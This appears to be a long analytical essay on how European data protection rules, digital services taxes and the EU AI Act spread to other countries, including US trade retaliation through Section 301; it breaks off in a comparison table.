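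The new laws created a problem, which the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) describes. Governments feared that companies would move their files to "data havens", countries with weak laws or none, and some governments began to require a licence to send personal data abroad. An expert committee considered having each country forbid any processing of foreigners' data that would be illegal where those people lived, but rejected this because people's rights would have depended on their country of residence. It preferred a common core of principles.

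Experts from ten countries, including Sweden and West Germany, worked out the details, and the convention, known as Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981. Countries that joined had to put its core principles into their own law. In return, other members would not normally restrict the flow of data to them. Sweden was the first to ratify it, in September 1982.

### Why the EU legislated

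The European Parliament called for a data protection law in 1975, 1976, 1979 and 1982. According to *Directive 95/46/EC* (2019), a chapter in a legal history of data protection, the Commission preferred to wait for the convention and then urge member states to ratify it. Several states were slow to do so. Meanwhile, the Commission had set a 1992 deadline for completing the single market, and conflicting data laws hindered this. The Commission proposed a directive in September 1990.

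In 1989 the French data protection authority would not let Fiat's French company send staff records to Turin until the Italian parent signed a contract promising to protect them. Italy had no general data protection law at the time. CORDIS's *Council adopts Directive on protection of personal data*, an EU notice from July 1995, reports that differences between national laws had obstructed such transfers even among countries that had ratified the convention.

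This gave small members influence that had little to do with the size of their markets. A country with a strict law could stop data from leaving for a country without one, and every refusal created a trade barrier inside a union meant to remove such barriers. The EU could have removed them by agreeing on weak rules, but the final text it adopted states that harmonisation "must not result in any lessening of the protection" in national laws. Under the Council of the European Union's *Directive 95/ /EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995), the draft that ministers had agreed in February, the strict countries in turn gave up the power to block data flows to other members on privacy grounds.

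This mechanism works only inside a union that can legislate for its members and wants to keep trade between them open. As EU members, Denmark and France can prompt EU legislation this way, while Australia cannot. The Commission has given the same reason, diverging national rules, for proposing the KIDS Act.

Individuals also helped bring the rules to the EU. Spiros Simitis, a Frankfurt law professor whose work Hesse's first commissioner had quoted in 1972, held that office from 1975 to 1991 and advised the European Commission on data protection. Sweden had less say in the EU directive because it joined the EU only in January 1995, after most of the negotiations. It then had to replace its pioneering law, and put a committee to work on this even before the EU had formally approved the directive (Öman 2004, *Implementing Data Protection in Law*).

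| Step | What it kept | What it changed | Who carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | No earlier model | Created an independent commissioner for public bodies | State government |
| Sweden, 1973 | Nothing clearly taken from Hesse | Required licences, including for businesses | Parliamentary committee |
| Convention 108, 1981 | Principles common to the national laws | Secured data flows between members; did not require licences or an independent authority | Experts from ten countries |
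| EU directive, 1995 | The convention's principles, in more detail | Required an independent authority in every member state and set a test for transfers to other countries | Commission, to complete the single market |
| GDPR, 2016 | The directive's principles, authorities and transfer test | Replaced national versions with one binding law; strengthened individual rights; allowed fines of up to 4% of global revenue | Commission and European Parliament |

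The principles of the early laws lasted better than the systems used to administer them. Sweden's licensing system disappeared, but independent supervision, which Hesse had introduced for its own state offices, is now compulsory throughout the EU.

### Bradford's five conditions

After 1995 the rules spread mainly from a large market to smaller ones. Bradford sets out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules become global through companies' own choices. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) builds on her account to forecast the reach of the EU's AI Act. The table applies her conditions to the GDPR and to Australia's age limit for social media.

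| Condition | EU and the GDPR | Australia and the age limit |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Yes. About 450 million people | No. About 27 million |
| Regulatory capacity | Yes, though enforcement is uneven. Meta received a fine of €1.2 billion in 2023 | Partly. It has a specialist regulator, but the maximum fine is A$49.5 million |
| Strict rules | Yes. Stricter than most others in 2016 | Yes, on this subject. The limit is 16, with no parental exemption |
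| Targets that cannot move away | Yes. The law protects people in the EU wherever the company is based | Yes. The law covers users in Australia wherever the platform is based |
| A product that is not separable | Often. The rules affect how a company collects and stores data from the start | No. A platform can check ages in Australia alone |

The Australian Institute of International Affairs considers Australia's standards less stringent than the EU's. That may be true of its digital rules as a whole, but the age limit is stricter than what the European Commission has proposed. Australia lacks a large market, heavy penalties and a rule that is hard to confine to one country.

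Of these, a small jurisdiction is bound to lack only the first, a large market. Its parliament can raise fines, and it can regulate features that companies build into a product early, which Siegmann and Anderljung expect would make separate versions more expensive. Market size still matters, because a company can leave instead of complying.

Suppose that complying with a new rule in a small market costs a company $20 million a year. Keeping a second version of the product for other countries would cost another $15 million, while applying the rule everywhere would lose the company $10 million in sales elsewhere. Applying it everywhere is cheaper, at $30 million against $35 million. A company that earns $200 million in the small market will therefore stay and spread the rule, but one that earns only $25 million there will do better to leave. If a second version costs only $2 million, complying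 in the small market alone costs $22 million, so the company stays but the rule doesn't spread. Australia's age limit resembles this last case, and Meta's removal of news in Canada was a partial exit.

Hesse had failed on a different condition in 1970, because a company could have escaped its rules by moving its files to a computer across the state border. The GDPR prevents this by protecting people in the EU even when a company processes their data elsewhere. It also made Europe a larger market in practice. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that companies had less reason to adopt the 1995 directive worldwide because each member state had its own version.

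### How far the laws have spread

By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year had adopted them since Sweden did, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts only 144 countries (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). Part of the gap may come from laws that countries have passed but not yet put into effect.

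The GDPR cannot have caused most of these countries to legislate. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an earlier count by Greenleaf of 126 laws in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. That is nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. The GDPR's influence is easier to see in laws that countries have rewritten since then. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concludes that revisions now matter more than first laws.

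#### Adequacy decisions

One reason for other countries to follow the EU is access to its data. Under the 1995 directive and the GDPR, the European Commission can decide that another country's protection is "adequate", and companies may then send personal data there without further safeguards. Otherwise they usually need special contracts or another legal basis for each transfer. The EU thus offers outside countries the bargain that Convention 108 had offered its members.

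Adequacy can also restrain a country that already has a European-style law. When Britain amended its version of the GDPR in 2025, it risked losing its adequacy status. Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Commission gave itself extra time to examine the changes, found British protection still "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and renewed its decisions in December 2025. The renewal is temporary, so Britain will have to meet that standard again to keep its status.

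The United States has had more favourable treatment. It has no general federal privacy law, but the Commission has approved three arrangements for American companies that promise to follow certain rules. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, and the Commission approved the third in 2023. A smaller country would probably have had to change its law, but European companies depend too heavily on American cloud services for the EU to cut off data transfers to the United States.

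#### Japan, Brazil, India and California

Japan's experience shows the influence and limits of EU adequacy decisions. Japan strengthened its privacy law and created an independent regulator before the Commission found its protections adequate in 2019. Japan also adopted supplementary rules to close the remaining gaps, but these apply only to data that arrives from Europe. Japanese companies must therefore give some Europeans' data more protection than they must give Japanese customers' data.

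Brazil passed its data protection law in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. The law has many of the same rights and principles, and it covers foreign companies that serve people in Brazil. But the government had held its first public consultation on a data protection bill in 2010, so the GDPR probably shaped the law's contents and helped it pass more than it created the demand for one. Brazil limited fines to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation. In September 2025 the Commission published a draft decision that Brazil's data protection was adequate.

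India moved towards the European model and then partly away from it. In 2017 its Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, and the next year a government committee drafted a bill that borrowed heavily from the GDPR. The government withdrew a later version in 2022 and passed a much shorter law in 2023, with wide exemptions for the state. Companies had no rules for applying it until November 2025. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* lists those rules among the past year's main developments.

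California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, largely because a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter measure to voters. The law gives people rights to see and delete their data, as the GDPR does. But companies don't have to show a legal ground before collecting data, and they can sell it unless people opt out. Voters moved the law closer to the European model in 2020 by adding a right to correct data and creating a dedicated privacy agency.

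By July 2026, 24 American states had passed general privacy laws, according to *International and U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know*. Many modeled theirs on Virginia's 2021 law rather than California's, which businesses found harder to accept. There is still no general federal privacy law. All four followers have smaller economies than the EU, so none is an example of a rule spreading to a larger jurisdiction.

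### Did companies extend the GDPR worldwide?

Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the GDPR's main rights to customers everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung report that it also requires all its suppliers to comply with the regulation, and that multinational clients have put similar pressure on Australian software firms with no European customers. Contracts like these can spread a rule to other countries without any government there adopting it.

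Facebook, by contrast, confirmed in April 2018 that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, which put them outside the GDPR. When WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, changed its privacy terms in 2021, some of the most criticised changes applied only outside Europe. Several American newspapers blocked European readers, who brought them little revenue.

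The broadest evidence comes from the economist Christian Peukert and three colleagues, who followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites reduced their connections to outside technology providers, many of which collect data on visitors, including websites that the GDPR did not bind. This suggests that the GDPR changed how websites work, at least in the first six months. It does not show that companies gave everyone European rights, because a website can reduce these connections without giving anyone a legal right to see or delete their data.

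The difference probably depends on what a company sells. A business that charges for software loses little money by offering the same rights everywhere, and it gains customers' trust. An advertising company loses revenue whenever it collects less data, so it has more reason to pay for separate versions.

### Would the laws have come anyway?

Many countries would probably have passed some kind of privacy law without Europe. Hesse and Sweden acted separately on the same worries, which every country that computerised its government and banks eventually faced. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also issued privacy guidelines in 1980, so legislators had another model.

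The contents of data protection laws outside Europe are hard to explain without European influence. Greenleaf tested this in 2012 by identifying ten features of the EU's 1995 directive that appeared in neither the OECD's guidelines nor the Council of Europe's original Convention 108. Of 33 laws from outside Europe, 19 had at least seven of the ten features, and 13 had at least nine. Legislators working independently would be unlikely to choose so many of the same features so often. Some scholars still give the Council of Europe more of the credit and speak of a "Strasbourg Effect", after its home city. The two explanations are compatible because the directive built on the convention, but the ten features came from the EU.

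CEPA, which maps the GDPR's spread, finds that countries copied it partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Albania's law of December 2024 declares its alignment with the GDPR, but the law is a weak example of persuasion because Albania is applying to join the EU and will have to adopt its rules anyway.

A stronger objection is that many of these laws exist mostly on paper. China's 2021 law gives people GDPR-like protection against companies but does little to restrain the state. Ecuador passed its law in 2021 and Indonesia in 2022, yet the IAPP lists both among the countries that have only recently introduced enforcement agencies. The number of laws is therefore a poor measure of how well people's data is protected.

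The early laws in Sweden and Hesse also had weaknesses. Ilshammar concludes that Sweden's Data Act restricted access to personal data "at least on paper", but that government databases could generally keep growing. Hesse's commissioner could not issue orders. Both laws spread before anyone had shown that they worked well, much as Australia's age limit has.

### Europe loosens its own rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package aimed to make Europe more competitive by reducing the burden of regulation. One change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that had no realistic way to identify the person. Others would make it easier to train AI systems on personal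 data.

Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaints brought down the first two American data arrangements, called the proposal "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years". IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* reports that the technology companies' association CCIA wanted it to go further. Stieffatre's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* found that Germany favoured reopening the GDPR, while Slovenia, Estonia and Austria opposed it.

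The member states have since softened the plan. Their first compromise, in March 2026, dropped the new definition of personal data, a change France and Poland welcomed in the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the compromise an improvement in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still wanted the whole package rejected. The Council's June text again included a change to the definition, with an added safeguard, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. By the autumn the governments had a negotiating position that would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach and add safeguards to an exemption for sensitive data in AI systems. Gibson Dunn's *European Data Protection Newsletter* notes that talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has settled its own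 position.

There is little sign so far that countries with GDPR-style laws are loosening them in response to the Commission's proposal. Britain amended its law in June 2025, but that was five months before the proposal. Other governments have good reason to wait, since the final text could still change a great deal. If the EU does relax its rules, its adequacy test should become easier to pass, because the Commission compares other countries' laws with the EU's own. Governments could then weaken their laws without losing access to European data. Until they did, some countries that copied the GDPR would have stricter rules than the EU.

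## Taxes on digital services and American trade retaliation

Countries that tax digital services risk losing access to the American market, because most of the companies that pay are American and the US government regards the taxes as an attack on them. By contrast, countries that copied the EU's data protection law got easier access to European data.

### How the tax works

A digital services tax takes a few per cent of the revenue that a large company earns from users in one country. Ordinary corporate tax misses much of this money. International rules about a century old let countries tax a company mainly where it does its work, and give only limited rights to the country where its customers live (Gao, 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*). But a company can now sell advertising aimed at millions of people in a country where it has almost no staff.

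Poland published a draft digital services tax in July 2026. According to KPMG's *Poland* (2026), it would cover groups with more than €1 billion of revenue worldwide and PLN 25 million (about €6 million) from the taxed services in Poland. Those services are targeted advertising, platforms that connect users with one another, and the sale of user data.

Suppose a platform earns PLN 40 billion from advertising worldwide and shows 2.5% of its ads to users in Poland. Its Polish revenue is PLN 1 billion, so the 3% tax comes to PLN 30 million. If the company makes a 20% profit on that revenue, the tax equals 15% of its profit. At a 5% margin it equals 60%, and a company making a loss would still owe the tax. Poland's draft lets companies subtract their Polish corporate income tax, research costs and capital investment from the tax itself. A platform that owed PLN 8 million in corporate tax and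 spent PLN 12 million on a data centre would therefore pay PLN 10 million in digital tax, while one that spent PLN 22 million on the data centre would pay none.

Most of these taxes apply only to groups with at least €750 million of worldwide revenue, which few local rivals have. In France, the advertising firm Criteo was one of very few domestic companies large enough to owe the tax. CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) argues that American companies have borne the overwhelming share of the cost. But Google and Amazon added fees for advertisers and sellers in several of these countries, so local businesses pay part of it.

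### From a failed EU proposal to national taxes

In 2016 India introduced a 6% levy on what foreign companies earned from online advertising. France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019. PwC, an accounting firm, calls France the first country to do so and credits it with setting a precedent for others. The French tax had a model in the 3% tax that the European Commission proposed for the whole EU in 2018. Cullen International's *Update on digital services taxes in Europe* (2025) recounts that member states failed to agree on the proposal. EU tax laws need unanimity, and Ireland and the Nordic members objected.

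Several governments then introduced their own taxes after failing to agree on a joint one. The Italian and Austrian taxes took effect in January 2020, Turkey's in March, Britain's in April and Spain's in January 2021. India added a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in April 2020. Canada passed its tax in June 2024 and applied it to revenue going back to 2022.

The French, Italian and Spanish taxes cover nearly the same three activities as the Commission's draft, which is good evidence that they share a source. Most of the taxes also use the €750 million threshold, but this is weaker evidence because international tax rules already used that figure to define a large group.

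France's example did not spread to any larger economy. Britain announced its tax in October 2018, before a bill reached the French parliament, and India's levy was already two years old. Germany considered a 10% tax on digital advertising in 2025 but has not enacted one. However, the taxes spread widely among countries of similar or smaller size. According to EconoFact's *The US*, 19 countries have a digital services tax and another 21 have proposed one.

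### The agreement that was meant to replace them

France and most of the others described their taxes as temporary. More than 140 countries were negotiating a plan, called Pillar One, to let governments tax part of the profits of the world's largest companies where the companies' customers live. In October 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain promised to drop their taxes once the plan took effect, and the United States agreed to end its threats of retaliation. Turkey and India soon accepted the same terms.

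Pillar One needed a treaty that could not work without the United States, where ratification takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Senators had little reason to approve it. The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, cites a congressional estimate that the plan would reduce federal revenue by $1.4 billion. The 2021 truce lapsed without a treaty, and in January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the framework. Governments that had promised to repeal their taxes when the plan took effect could no longer expect that to happen.

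### Section 301, step by step

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) retaliate against foreign practices that it judges unfair to American business. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A company or anyone else with an interest petitions USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also open a case on its own initiative.
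2. USTR asks the foreign government for consultations, and a committee of officials holds public hearings.
3. USTR decides whether the practice is unfair and burdens American commerce. Unless a trade agreement is at issue, it generally does so within 12 months.
4. If the finding goes against the foreign government, USTR chooses a response, such as a tariff, and must carry it out within 30 days. The measure ends after four years unless someone asks for it to continue.

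A retaliatory tariff can fall on a different industry from the one that caused the dispute, as the market research firm TrendForce (2026) points out. American officials can therefore target exporters that have influence over their home government.

USTR opened a case against France in July 2019 and ruled against it that December. Its first list of tariff targets covered about $2.4 billion of imports, including sparkling wine and handbags. It later cut the list to cosmetics, soaps and leather goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigations*. In June 2020 it opened cases against ten more jurisdictions (Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* (2020)). USTR's official chronology, *Section 301*, records findings in January 2021 against Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey. USTR closed the other four cases,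 against Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU.

USTR announced tariffs of 25% on about $3.4 billion of imports from the seven countries but immediately suspended them to allow time for the tax negotiations. The tariffs would have cost importers up to $850 million a year. The truce ended the cases in November 2021, before importers had paid any of the tariffs.

### Who gave way

On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. The Canadian government cancelled the tax two days later, the night before companies had to make their first payments. India had abolished its levy on online sellers in August 2024 and ended the one on advertising in April 2025, while it was negotiating a trade deal with Washington. Turkey has kept its tax but is cutting the rate. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026) names both Turkey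 and Canada as having yielded to American pressure.

The third column of the table divides American goods imports from each country in 2024 by that country's annual output. The five taxes marked as in force were still operating in July 2026, and there was no sign by early December that any government had repealed its tax.

| Country | Main rate | Goods exports to the US (% of output) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
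| Canada | 3% | 18 | Dropped in June 2025 |
| India | 6% on advertising, 2% on online sales | 2 | Dropped in 2024 and 2025 |
| Turkey | 7.5% | 1 | Cut to 5% in 2026 and due to fall to 2.5% in January 2027 |
| Austria | 5% | 3–4 | In force |
| Italy | 3% | 3 | In force, and extended to more companies in 2025 |
| France | 3% | 2 | In force; a plan to double the rate failed |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2 | In force |
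| Spain | 3% | 1 | In force |

Trade dependence explains Canada's decision well. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. A new 10% tariff on those exports would have cost about $41 billion a year if trade had stayed the same, roughly forty times what the tax was expected to raise. The same tariff on British goods would have cost about five times what Britain's tax raises.

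Dependence on the American market does not explain what India and Turkey did, since they rely on it no more than France or Britain does. India wanted a trade deal and had already promised, under the 2021 truce, to give up its levy on online sellers. EU members have some protection because they negotiate on trade as a bloc, so the United States cannot easily strike a separate bargain with Italy or Austria. But Britain negotiates alone, and in May 2025 it secured lower American tariffs on its cars without giving up its digital services tax. Eight countries are too few to show which factor matters most.

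Dropping their digital taxes brought Canada and India little relief from American tariffs. About a month after Canada dropped its tax, Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35%, and in August 2025 he raised the tariff on many Indian goods to 50%. His stated reasons were unrelated to digital taxes. Governments still deciding what to do about their own digital taxes could see that repeal did not protect a country from other tariffs.

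### Poland and the threat of a 100% tariff

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that taxes American companies' digital services. He said it would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). In his post he complained about European countries that were close to introducing a tax and promised the tariff "if they proceed", so he may not have meant it for countries that already had such a tax.

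The threat was harder to carry out than it sounded. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and Section 301 normally requires an investigation before tariffs can be imposed. USTR might be able to revive its 2021 findings against Britain, France and the others, but it had never investigated Poland, the European country with the most advanced plan for a new tax.

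Poland's government stood by its plan for a digital services tax. The finance minister, Andrzej Domański, had already said that "we are the ones who set taxes in Poland" (Bloomberg Tax, *Poland Stands By Digital Services Tax Plan, Rebuffing US Threats*, 2026). Within a week of Trump's post, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, promised that work would continue (Trela, *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa*, 2026), and he published the draft a month later. Polskie Radio reports expected revenue of PLN 31.7 billion over ten years, or about €740 million a year.

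Domestic opposition may be a bigger obstacle to Poland's tax. Gawkowski has acknowledged that some members of the governing coalition do not support it, and President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Trump, could veto it (Notes from Poland (2026)). The tax is planned to start on 1 January 2027, but in early December there was no sign that parliament had passed the bill. Belgium's governing parties have agreed to introduce a tax by 2027 if there is no European or global one. Trump does not appear to have imposed the 100% tariff on any country.

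### From taxes to regulation

American officials have increasingly made the same threat against rules that are not taxes. The EU fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million, Google €2.95 billion and Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That December, USTR responded by naming European companies that do well in America, including the software firm SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, and warning that it could restrict or charge fees on foreign services (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Tariffs on goods would hardly affect such companies.

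US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress in April 2026 that his office had possible Section 301 actions "in draft", and named the EU, Australia and South Korea. He said he wanted changes in policy more than tariffs, and gave France's decision not to raise its tax to 6% as an example of what pressure could achieve (The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026)). He overstated his case, because although the French government opposed the increase partly for fear of retaliation, the National Assembly rejected the increase along with the rest of a budget bill that almost every party disliked.

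In March, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, called for a comprehensive investigation of foreign digital rules, arguing that they discriminate against American firms. In July, 25 members of Congress asked Trump to investigate the EU's Digital Services Act and its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors (Euronews 2026).

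The EU fined Google another €890 million on 23 July for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store. Greer replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

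After the announcement on social media, USTR still had to publish a notice defining what it would investigate before a case could open, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. The tariffs it proposed in November against the EU, China and a dozen other economies concern excess manufacturing capacity, not the EU's digital laws (USTR (2026)). They may still give American negotiators something to trade for changes to those laws.

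Australia is at an earlier stage. After its parliament passed the news levy in August 2026, some Republicans called for retaliation against the country, described in one headline as a "loser country". Gao had warned that the levy looked much like a digital services tax, even though platforms can reduce it by paying publishers. No formal case against Australia appears to have followed by early December. Australia's goods exports to the United States are worth only about 1% of its output, so a tariff would hurt it far less than it would hurt Canada.

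Brazil is the only country against which a case covering digital rules has led to formal action. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* dates the case to July 2025 and lists subjects including digital trade and electronic payments, as well as ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation. In November 2026 USTR was asking for comments on changes to its measures. Because the case combines so many complaints, it is impossible to tell how much of the penalty is for Brazil's digital rules.

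### Stopping the spread or raising its price

American threats have worked best against taxes that had not yet raised any money. Canada dropped its tax before collecting any revenue, and New Zealand abandoned its bill in May 2025. Malaysia promised in a trade agreement that October not to impose discriminatory digital taxes. A finance minister who gives up a tax at this stage loses only forecast revenue and does not have to replace money the government already collects.

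That revenue has grown quickly. By CCIA's figures, the British, French, Italian, Spanish and Austrian taxes together brought in $1.6 billion in 2021 and $3.6 billion in 2025. Italy's receipts rose by about 40% in euros in 2025, after it removed the minimum revenue a company had to earn in Italy before owing the tax. None of the five countries has repealed its tax despite years of American threats.

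The record on regulation is shorter but similar. Australia enacted its levy four months after the White House denounced the draft, and the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act less than two months after Trump announced his investigation. South Korea has made a concession, promising in its trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy, but ITIF still wants an investigation of foreign digital rules that goes well beyond taxes.

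The home country of the regulated companies can therefore stop a rule from spreading to governments that depend heavily on its market. For most others, it has only made adopting the rule less attractive. The effect is probably larger than the list of repeals suggests, because the list omits governments that never proposed a tax for fear of tariffs. The same fear may have stalled some of the 21 countries with unfinished proposals, while others were waiting for the global agreement.

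The effectiveness of the threats also depends on governments believing that they can avoid tariffs by complying. In July 2026 the United States put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from about 60 trading partners, including the EU, over forced labour (South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026)). The November proposals would add to these tariffs. A European government that expects to face tariffs for other reasons has less to gain by giving up its digital services tax.

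## The EU AI Act and the countries that copied, softened or refused it

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a European law that would do for artificial intelligence what the GDPR had done for personal data. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Several governments have since passed laws that borrow from it, but all of their economies are smaller than the EU's, and their laws mostly leave out the parts that would cost companies the most.

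### What the Act requires and when

The Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing borrowers and assisting in surgery, remain legal, but companies that make systems for them must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. Companies must also label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes no duties on most other AI systems.

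A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which other companies build into their own products. The European Parliament and the member states added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making biological weapons, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

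The rules take effect in stages, and the EU has postponed the largest group of them. The dates below come mainly from a comparison by the law firm Cooley.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
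| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

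The delays came in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 along with changes to the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the law's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. One reason for the delays was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary by its research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

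Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed those demands, with changes "more cosmetic than real". That is true of most of the high-risk rules, which will still apply in full when the new dates arrive. Machinery is an exception, because the Omnibus moved it out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and into the EU's separate law on machine safety.

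### Why the EU is the smaller party

The EU has a smaller economy than the United States, and the companies it most needs to regulate are foreign. The leading AI developers are American, followed by Chinese ones, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is much smaller. The EU can fine these companies or keep their models off its market. But if a company left, European businesses would lose tools that their competitors elsewhere could still use.

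The United States is the only jurisdiction with an economy clearly larger than the EU's, since China's is about the same size at market exchange rates. A South Korean or Brazilian law modelled on the Act would show European influence, but not the spread of rules to a larger jurisdiction. That would require the US government to adopt similar rules, or American companies to apply the EU's rules at home.

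### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted from the Commission's draft that parts of the Act would spread through both law and practice. They described four ways other governments might come to adopt similar rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought governments might use the Act as a blueprint because they trusted the EU's drafting or had seen the rules work. They expected this mainly in countries smaller than the United States and China, especially those that needed compatible rules and had no large AI companies to object. Some countries have since adopted softened versions, including South Korea, despite its large technology companies. Siegmann and Anderljung were also right that the US federal government was much less likely to follow. They thought China might, but it has kept to its own narrower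 rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

The EU could also promote its rules through international bodies, such as the organisations that set technical standards. So far this has achieved little, partly because the EU's own standards are late. The Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in 2024, but it contains broad principles and few of the Act's specific duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a renewed European push for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

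A third channel is corporate lobbying. A multinational that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to lobby other governments to impose them on its local rivals. The evidence of this for AI is weak. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to treat developers that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with the state's own rules. That would have spared OpenAI a second set of duties without imposing European ones on anyone else.

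The EU could also attach conditions to access, as it does when it lets European data flow freely to countries whose data protection it judges adequate. Siegmann and Anderljung considered this implausible for AI because the Act was unlikely to contain an equivalent test, and the final Act has none. A government that ignores the Act therefore loses nothing comparable.

#### Which products would change

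Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would be most likely to sell their European version elsewhere if compliance required "early forking", a change made so early in development that the two versions would have to be produced separately from then on. Changing a model's training data is an early fork, unlike adding a notice to a chatbot. A single version is also more likely when the same companies sell worldwide and when buyers see EU compliance as a sign of quality.

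The Commission estimated that compliance would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had ordered put the figure as high as 17%. Companies pay much of this cost only once, so extending a compliant product to other countries should cost less than these figures.

| Part of the Act | Predicted spread by practice | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Correct so far |
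| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | Too early to judge. The rules start in August 2028, and most no longer apply directly to machinery |
| Hiring and management of workers | Plausible | Too early to judge. The rules start in December 2027 |
| Credit, education and government uses | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly local | Too early to judge |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Largely correct for safety frameworks |
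| Disclosure and labelling | Likely for some, but weak | Unclear, because some developers already labelled AI images and China has its own labelling rule |

Because of the delays, their most confident prediction, about high-risk products, is still untested. Their prediction about general-purpose models was more tentative, since the draft they studied did not regulate those models, but it has the most evidence behind it.

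### What other countries borrowed

The table compares the Act with four national laws and Brazil's bill.

| | Banned uses | High-risk uses | General-purpose models | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Nine practices | Checks before sale, risk management, human oversight | Documentation for all, risk assessment for the most capable | 7% of global revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | Partly in force |
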